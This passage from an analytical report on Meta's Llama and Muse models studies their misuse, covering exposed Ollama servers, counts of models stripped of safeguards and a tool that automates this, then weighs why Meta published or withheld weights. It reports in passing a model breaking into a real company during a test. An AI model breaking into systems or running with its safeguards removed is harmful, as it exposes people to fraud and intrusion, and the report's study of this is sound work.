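| Police data tool, 2024 | Llama, version not reported | Possible surveillance | Strong: the developers' own paper | Probably |
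| CopyCop, 2025 | Probably a derivative of Llama 3 8B | Fake news sites | Strong for Llama, moderate for the version | Yes: it had probably used OpenAI's tools before |
| Peer Review, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Possible surveillance of protesters abroad | Moderate: named in code that may never have run | Yes: the same user also referred to Qwen and DeepSeek |

The main reason to think that Llama added little risk is that another model could probably have done the work in each of these cases. This argument is harder to apply to a whole market. Any single role-play site could have used Mistral's model after September 2023, but if the developers Fortune cited were right, Llama helped the market for such sites develop sooner. Lin and colleagues also suggested that Llama 2's popularity had encouraged other companies, including Mistral and Alibaba, to publish weights, so some of the competing models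 may not have been released without Llama.

### Scans of exposed servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the computer's owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet may be able to use the model. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched for such computers for 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that they found 175,108 in 130 countries. Llama was the most common family of models by every measure, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. At least 23% of the computers had a Llama model, since 40,694 had both Llama and Qwen2. Some of these Llama models may have come from developers other than Meta, if the family label reflects a model's design rather than who trained it.

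The total is much larger than the number of computers exposed at any one time. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately counted 10,600.

Few of the computers showed signs of bad intent by their operators. According to the Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. SentinelLABS found at least 201 computers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. If the instructions it couldn't read were similar, there would be about 800 such computers, or under 0.5% of the total.

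The owners may also be victims. A stranger could use an exposed model to write spam while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the computers offered models that could operate other software. People do look for these machines. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* described some of the attempts as efforts to find out which models were available, and called them an early warning. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". A scan can't establish this, because it records how a computer is set up, not what people ask the model to do. It also misses computers that keep Ollama's normal settings, which a careful criminal would have good reason to use.

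Meta declined to answer when asked about developers' responsibility for such misuse, and pointed to its protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, said laboratories can't answer for every misuse by others, but still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm and provide tools to reduce it.

### Counts of altered models

The largest counts come from Hugging Face, where people publish models whose safeguards they have removed. Two studies searched it in different ways.

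| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | September 2026 |
| What counts | Any model without working safeguards, including some that never had any | Models whose safeguards someone removed, copies of them, and related datasets |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Share connected to Llama | 53% of the 5,294 models with a published configuration use Llama's design | About 30% |
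| How the researchers checked | Tested 84 of the models, all uncensored | One language model sorted the results; no human check |

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that 57% of its total was based on Western models and that Llama accounted for 52% of those, or about 30% of the total. The higher figure from Lin and colleagues is a poor measure of Meta's role, because other companies have used Llama's design for models they trained themselves. None of the ten most downloaded models on Lin and colleagues' list came from Meta. The most downloaded, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter model, which counted as uncensored because it was released without safeguards.

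Most entries in both studies are copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed versions of them that need less memory. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed versions. Hugging Face has since removed one of those accounts, but other people had already copied its files elsewhere. Acting against a few big accounts would still remove far more files than acting against the more than 1,000 people who alter models, most of whom had published only one.

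Llama's share of new altered models has probably fallen. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new entries in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed at around half since. 10a Labs attributed the change to how widely people use Qwen, not to a particular preference for Chinese models.

Altering a model has also become much easier. It took some knowledge of how language models work until late 2025, when a programmer published a free tool that automates it. The number of new altered models then rose from about 89 a month to 338. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation, reported that the tool's creator counted more than 3,500 models made with it and 13 million downloads. These numbers may be inflated. Figures from 10a Labs imply that people had used the tool to make only about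 800 original models by early March, two and a half months earlier, so the creator's total probably includes copies.

Noam Schwartz, head of the AI safety company Alice, said in a public radio report carried by WYSU (2026) that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do a job that once needed a senior specialist. House members had watched a demonstration of altered models in April. Alice sells protection against such dangers, but its claim agrees with the jump that 10a Labs measured. Alice also counted thousands of altered models with millions of downloads, according to *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026).

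Removing safeguards has a large effect. When Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of models, the uncensored ones answered 69% of them and the others 23%. But an answer isn't necessarily correct or useful, and the studies didn't test whether it would help someone commit a crime. People also have innocent reasons for wanting an uncensored model, such as writing violent fiction, testing their own company's security, or avoiding needless refusals like those of Llama 2-Chat.

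To get closer to actual use, both studies searched GitHub for software that relied on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. Lin and colleagues had found 229 projects a year earlier. Two security professionals reviewed them and judged only 14, or 6%, to be designed for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. The difference could reflect a real increase, a broader definition or mistakes by the language model that did the sorting for 10a Labs. Most of the projects were obscure, with an average of seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of a like.

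Lin and colleagues also searched three criminal forums and found only 32 posts about uncensored open-weight models among the 16,106 listings they collected. The forums' best-known product, WormGPT, was advertised as running on GPT-J, a small open-weight model that predates LLaMA and is unrelated to Meta.

### Why more cases involve hosted models

The public record contains many more cases of crime and propaganda involving hosted models than involving Llama. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) alone described ten cases, including a probable task scam from Cambodia and several attempts at covert influence. OpenAI was still closing such accounts in 2026. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a group that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and automate its accounts, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described another in August.

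Some misuse of hosted models also did more obvious damage. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a romance scam targeting Indonesian men that was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to report on how much more money they could get from each victim. No published case connects Llama to fraud on that scale.

This could mean that criminals prefer hosted models, which are usually more capable and need no equipment, or that people notice misuse of hosted models more often. Both are probably true, but the difference in detection is so large that the number of reported cases is almost useless for comparing misuse of hosted and open-weight models.

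OpenAI has scammers' messages, their account details and a staff of investigators, but nobody has the equivalent for a model run on a private computer. Victims and spam filters receive only the finished text, which usually doesn't show what wrote it. Even when SentinelOne and Censys found exposed models, they often couldn't tell who was responsible, since nearly a fifth of the computers running them were on networks they couldn't classify.

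Most of the Llama cases became known because the people involved were careless or wanted publicity. The Chinese researchers published papers. Dougan talked about Llama in public and left the model's messages in the articles. The Peer Review user pasted the code into ChatGPT, and Muah.AI's customers discussed its models in a chat group. Misuse by someone who did none of these things would probably not appear in the record.

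Suppose a hosting company catches one in ten of the people who misuse its model, while outsiders discover one in 500 of those who misuse private copies. Ten reported cases of hosted misuse would then represent about 100 real ones, and two reported cases involving private copies would represent about 1,000. The example shows that there could be a lot of self-hosted misuse even if few cases are reported. It doesn't show that self-hosted misuse is more common, because nobody knows the true rates.

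The Financial Times noted that technically skilled groups had got around the safeguards of the most advanced closed models. They still leave a record that the company hosting the model can use to find them later. People with little technical skill can get altered models, and the developer has no record of how they use them.

The evidence so far is almost entirely about Llama. 10a Labs stopped collecting data in March 2026, five months before Meta published the first Muse weights, and none of the cases above involves a Muse model. This is weak reassurance about Muse, because misuse of earlier models took months to be reported. The press reported on Allie four months after LLaMA's release, OpenAI reported Peer Review seven months after Llama 3.1's release, and Reuters took well over a year to report on ChatBIT. By early December, Muse Spark Open had been available for seven weeks. It is too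 large for most home computers, so small-time abusers are more likely to use the much smaller Muse Glimmer.

### Mass-casualty harm

The worst harms these investigations, threat reports and surveys documented were sexual role-play about children and support for propaganda and repression. None of them traced a mass-casualty attack to a Llama model.

Defenders of open weights can argue that if Llama models made it much easier to kill large numbers of people, somebody might well have used them to do so by now. Anyone has been able to get LLaMA since it leaked in March 2023, and thousands of altered Llama models have circulated without safeguards. The absence of such an attack is also consistent with Meta's own experiments, which found no significant uplift from Llama 3.

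Critics can answer that such attacks are rare anyway, so a few years without one prove little. Suppose Llama's release had created a 10% chance of a mass-casualty attack each year, which almost everyone would consider unacceptable. There would still be about a two-in-three chance of no such attack since the leak. In addition, critics worry mainly about future models.

The poor detection of everyday misuse matters less for mass-casualty attacks, because nobody would overlook an attack that killed hundreds of people, and the police would search the attackers' computers. The defenders therefore have a good case about the Llama models, and the experiments support it. Their case is much weaker for newer models such as Muse Spark Open, whose immediate predecessor was probably the model that broke into a real company during a test.

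## Whether Meta opened its weights because it was behind

Some critics think Meta gave its models away less out of principle than because it was losing to OpenAI and Google, and that it would stop once it was winning. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to "blow open the field" with a free, powerful model. Two years later, Bernoff's *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* made the same argument about technology companies in general. He wrote that leaders prefer to keep their technology proprietary, and that companies behind them "always argue for open standards" to erode the leaders' advantage.

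### The claim and its predictions

A company that publishes a model's weights loses much of what it could have earned by selling access, because other companies can host the same model for less. In return, outsiders improve the model for free, more developers learn to use it, and rivals may have to cut their prices. The company should publish if these benefits are worth more than the lost sales.

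Suppose publishing a model's weights is worth $1 billion to a company. If the model is well behind the frontier and would earn only $200 million from customers, the company gains $800 million by giving it away. If the model is the best in the world and would earn $5 billion, giving it away costs the company a net $4 billion.

If Meta opens its weights because it is behind, it should have published its best model whenever it trailed, become more reluctant as it neared the frontier, and kept its best model closed once it took the lead. It should also publish its best model again if it falls back. But the argument assumes that the company wants to sell access to its models. A company without that business loses no sales by publishing, however good its model is.

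### How researchers measure the lag

Testing the claim requires an estimate of how far behind Meta was at each release. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each model's ability *C* and each test's difficulty *D* together, because models from different years took different tests and a simple average of their scores would not be comparable. The estimates are chosen so that σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)) is as close as possible to the model's actual score on the test, where *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

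To find the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and looks for the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It re-estimates all the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. If the open-weight model beats that date's best model in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counts it as having caught up. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, but Epoch calculated that the lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright.

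Epoch AI has published several estimates since 2024. *Time* reported the earliest, the next came out in October 2025, and Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists the later ones.

| Published | What Epoch compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Several benchmarks, and the computation used in training | About a year |
| October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
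| May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |

The estimated lag of open-weight models fell from a year to three months mostly because the method changed. The two studies covered much of the same period, so open-weight models can't have caught up by nine months between the first study and the second.

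Artificial Analysis, whose index ranked Llama 4 behind GPT-4o, also gives each model a single score. A programmer posting as yaroslavvb used these scores to calculate the lag in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counting the months between each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones and the first closed model to score as high. The gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. This method doesn't measure how far ahead the best closed model has moved. GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as GPT-5.4 from March, but as yaroslavvb acknowledged, Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

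The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of index. By the same rule, Epoch's scores put DeepSeek V3 only about three and a half months behind. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a blog post by an AI company, repeated the analysis for 18 of Artificial Analysis's separate measures and found an average lag of just under five months that hardly changed over time. Open-weight models had cut their lag in coding from 15 months to one or two, but had fallen further behind on most of the other measures.

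The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch acknowledged the same problem and added that leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models unreleased. Both factors make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. In his newsletter, Interconnects AI, Lambert complained that the Artificial Analysis index squeezes "far too many error bars, stories, and weaknesses into one metric". In another issue, he said open-weight models were very far behind on two unusual tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2.

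*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, instead of treating it as one continuous trend. It finds that a closed model jumped ahead at the start of each era. Open-weight models then took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. An estimate of how far open models lag therefore depends on its timing within this cycle.

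### Meta's distance from the frontier

The next table applies the simple rule to the scores Epoch published in May 2026. The rule measures the time since a closed model first scored at least as high.

| Meta's model | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag | Points behind the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 113.1 | GPT-4, March 2023 | At least 4 months | 13 |
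| Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | 122.7 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 months | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1 month | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 133.1 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 7 months | 12 |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 (closed) | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 2 months | 3 |

Epoch has no scores for closed models older than GPT-4, so its scores give only a minimum for Llama 2's lag. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, Llama 2 scored slightly below GPT-3.5, which had powered ChatGPT since November 2022, so the lag would be nearly eight months. Epoch's scores can't show how far behind the first LLaMA was, but DeepMind's Chinchilla had scored higher on MMLU 11 months before LLaMA's release.

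Maverick was also behind other open-weight models. It scored the same as DeepSeek V3, which was released more than three months earlier, and almost seven points below DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025.

Muse Spark Open came out after Epoch published these scores, but its lag was probably between two and seven months. Muse Spark 1.2, the hosted model it probably came from, reached a slightly higher score ten weeks earlier, so the lag was at least that long. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, which was about level with GPT-5.4 from March 2026, so the lag was probably no more than seven months.

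### Why estimates for Llama 3.1 range from 16 months to almost none

Llama 3.1 405B was the closest that Meta's published models have come to the frontier, so the claim that Meta opened its weights because it was behind depends heavily on how close that model was. Epoch's 2024 report put the lag at 16 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Epoch's newer scores put it at one month. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. It took 16 months for anyone to publish a model as good as GPT-4, but by then the best closed models were only a little better than GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 had nearly caught up with them too.

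GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The best score rose by only four points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 15 points in the next nine months. When the best score barely rises, a small difference in score can mean a lag of a year. Llama 3.1 405B scored just over six points more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from three months earlier, which cut Meta's lag from 13 months to one.

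Even the one-month figure is uncertain. In Epoch's October 2025 scores, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, which would make the lag more than two months. By May 2026 Epoch had re-estimated the scores, putting Llama 3.1 slightly ahead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI measured 51% for Llama 3.1, 49% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each result has a standard error of about three points, so even the difference from Claude could be chance. An annual report on the state of AI, covered by Fortune (2024), found that Llama 3.1 had equalled or narrowly passed GPT-4o on some benchmarks.

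Cloutier and colleagues were less impressed with Llama 3.1, which got 86 on their combined score for that era, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. On that score, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December. They also pointed out that OpenAI released o1-preview only seven weeks after Llama 3.1. Meta had therefore nearly caught up just before the closed models moved ahead again.

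None of these estimates shows that Llama 3.1 was the best model overall, and Meta was behind at every other release in the table. But how far behind it was varied a great deal, which makes it possible to test the claim.

### Zuckerberg's reasons in 2024

Zuckerberg published his fullest defence of open weights, a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. Much of it was about Meta's own interests. He wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and that he did not want Meta's AI products to depend on a rival's closed model in the same way.

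This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but it could have done so and kept the weights private. Zuckerberg argued that a model used by only one company would not attract the tools, chips and efficiency improvements that develop around a shared standard. Meta had already saved billions of dollars, he wrote, by publishing its designs for servers and data centres so that suppliers would standardise on them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April, he had estimated that if outsiders found a way to run Meta's models 10% more efficiently, Meta could save billions or tens of billions of dollars. A leading company would benefit from cheaper computing as much as a trailing one.

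Two of his other reasons are closer to what the critics suspected. According to Engadget, he expected AI to stay so competitive that Meta would give up little technical advantage by publishing any one model. This is true of a company that is level with its rivals or behind them, but much less so of one with a clear lead. Meta also had few sales to lose because, as he wrote, "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", unlike that of companies with closed models.

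He also defended openness on safety grounds. He argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors. In the interview with Patel, he said Meta might stop publishing its models if their capabilities changed in a way that made publishing them irresponsible, or if the model itself became the product. In the second case, he said, publishing would be a "trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not mention taking the lead as a reason to stop.

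In the same letter, he wrote that he expected future Llama models "to become the most advanced in the industry". It was odd to predict in a letter defending open weights that Meta would soon lead if he planned to stop publishing once it did. This is only modest evidence against the critics, since a prediction in a public letter is easy to make and Meta never had to act on it.

### Testing the claim against the releases

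Up to 2025, Meta was behind and published its weights, which fits the claim that it published because it was behind. But that record would also fit almost any theory on which Meta liked publishing weights. The only hint of reluctance came with the first LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers. Meta was far behind at the time, so if the claim were right, it should have been more open. Llama 3.1 405B is a somewhat better test. Meta had come within about a month of the frontier and expected to take the lead, so the claim implies that it should have begun to hold back. Instead, it published its largest model and relaxed the licence.

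Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 counts strongly against the simple claim that Meta opened its weights because it was behind. By Epoch's scores, Muse Spark was two months and three points behind the best closed models, further behind than Llama 3.1 405B had been when Meta released its weights.

Meta didn't present Muse Spark as the best model in the world. On launch day it acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and at long autonomous tasks, where the leading companies were making most of their money. Someone defending the claim could reply that Muse Spark could still have been the best, since Epoch's range for its score runs from 151.5 to 163.7. They could also argue that Meta closed Muse Spark because it expected the model's successors to lead, but Meta had expected the same of Llama in 2024 and still published the weights.

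The second half of the claim, that Meta would stop once it led, remains untested because Meta has never clearly led.

Critics can defend a modified version of the idea, in which a company sells its best model and gives away older ones that no longer earn much. This describes October 2026 well, when Meta kept Muse Wonder closed and three days later published a model that Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder had both overtaken. The modified claim can hold whether Meta was first or fourth, as long as customers would pay for the newer model.

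The modified claim fits the Llama models less well. From 2023 to 2025 Meta published the best language model it had finished, including Llama 3.1 405B, which it could presumably have sold in competition with GPT-4o. Critics have to add that Meta was not yet trying to sell access. The theory then works, but it explains the change in policy mainly by Meta's decision to sell access rather than by its distance from the frontier.

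### Rival explanations

The table compares the simple claim with five other explanations.

| Explanation | Llama 3.1 405B published, July 2024 | Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Muse Wonder closed and Muse Spark Open published, October 2026 | Muse Ember closed, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta was behind | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits only Muse Spark Open | Doesn't fit |
| Safety | Fits | Possible | Fits | Doesn't fit |
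| Size and cost | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Selling access | Fits | Partly fits | Fits | Fits |
| New leadership | Fits | Fits | Fits only Muse Wonder | Fits |
| Chinese competition | No clear prediction | Doesn't fit | Fits only Muse Spark Open | Doesn't fit |

Safety concerns could explain most of Meta's decisions. Its tests found little added danger from Llama 3, and it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. But if safety were the deciding factor, Meta should be most willing to publish its weakest models. It has withheld the weights of Ember, a small model for routine work, and of the original Muse Spark, which was weaker than the published version. Meta could have given the original April model the same extra training. There may have been no demand for it by October, but that would not be a safety reason. Safety may still be the main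 reason Meta withheld Wonder's weights.

Model size, which Zuckerberg mentioned to investors in 2025, does not explain which models Meta released, since it published its two largest finished models and kept the small Ember closed. Cost is a more plausible factor, because the more Meta spends on training, the more it needs a return, but this is an argument for selling access.

Selling access explains the most. In 2024 Zuckerberg's reason for publishing was that Meta did not sell access to models, and Meta stopped publishing its best models at about the time it started to sell access. This also matches the commercial condition he had given Patel. In April 2026 only selected partners could build on Muse Spark, so Meta could not have earned much from access at first, but it opened the service to other developers three months later. Selling access also explains why Meta treated two small models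 differently. Muse Glimmer runs on a customer's own computer, where Meta could not have charged for each use, while Meta sells Ember by the token. Even the licence for Muse Spark Open fits, since it requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Meta.

This explanation has two weaknesses. Meta has not published what it earns from access, and the amount may be trivial next to its advertising revenue. Meta also offered Muse Spark for free through its own apps, so it may have wanted to keep the model's advantages for those products instead of selling them. If Meta had released the weights, rivals could have used them in competing assistants. Zuckerberg raised this concern with investors in 2025, when he asked whether publishing a model mainly helped competitors.

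The change of leadership in Meta's AI division can explain why the policy changed after Llama 4, but not why the same leaders kept the weights of Muse Spark closed in April and published those of a later version in October. Either something else changed between those months, or they always meant to publish models some time after selling them.

Competition from China may be what changed. On the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg called for lower barriers in the United States so that its open-weight models could compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Moonshot had released its powerful Kimi K3 less than four weeks earlier. By Lambert's count, if Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam had not been released, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.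 He also found that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more readily than equally good Chinese ones, so Meta could expect many developers to use its model even if it wasn't the best open-weight model.

But if Meta's main aim had been to beat Chinese models, it should have published Muse Spark's weights in April. Epoch scored the model five points above GLM-5.1, the best open-weight model on its list at the time. By October, Muse Spark Open was behind both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Meta also had a stronger model by then, Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights it has not published. Constantin reported that in September Wang called that model better than any Chinese one. Chinese competition probably affected when Meta resumed publishing weights, but it did not lead Meta to publish those of its best model.

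### What one company's history can prove

Being behind is not enough to make a company publish its weights. Muse Spark is one example, and there are others from other companies. Epoch's list includes Mistral Large from February 2024, Grok 3 from February 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from September 2025. These three were behind the best models when they came out, and their developers offered them only as hosted models.

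Being behind may still be close to necessary for a company to publish the weights of its best model. Since GPT-4 came out, no open-weight model that Epoch scored has been ahead of every closed one. OpenAI did publish weights while it was at or near the front. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150, as a hosted model. Meta did much the same 14 months later, publishing a weaker model and selling a stronger one. OpenAI's releases support the modified claim, though a company that held back its strongest models purely for safety would do the same.

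Meta's history is much less useful for explaining why it acted. It has made only about a dozen major releases, and Zuckerberg was in charge for all of them, so they are not independent tests. Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, Meta changed the leadership of its AI work, sharply increased its spending, started to sell access to models and got closer to the frontier. Because all of this happened within a year, the releases alone can't show which change mattered most, or whether any one would have been enough. Several explanations could also be true at once. For example, Meta could have closed Wonder because it was both more profitable and more dangerous.

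Meta's next decisions could help distinguish some of these explanations. If Meta is mainly protecting its sales of access, it should publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, its second-best line since October, once sales have largely moved to Wonder. If safety is the main concern, the timing should depend on the results of Meta's tests for open weights, and Meta should publish those results. The critics' original claim would look much more plausible if Meta fell a year behind again, kept its sales business, and still gave away its best model.
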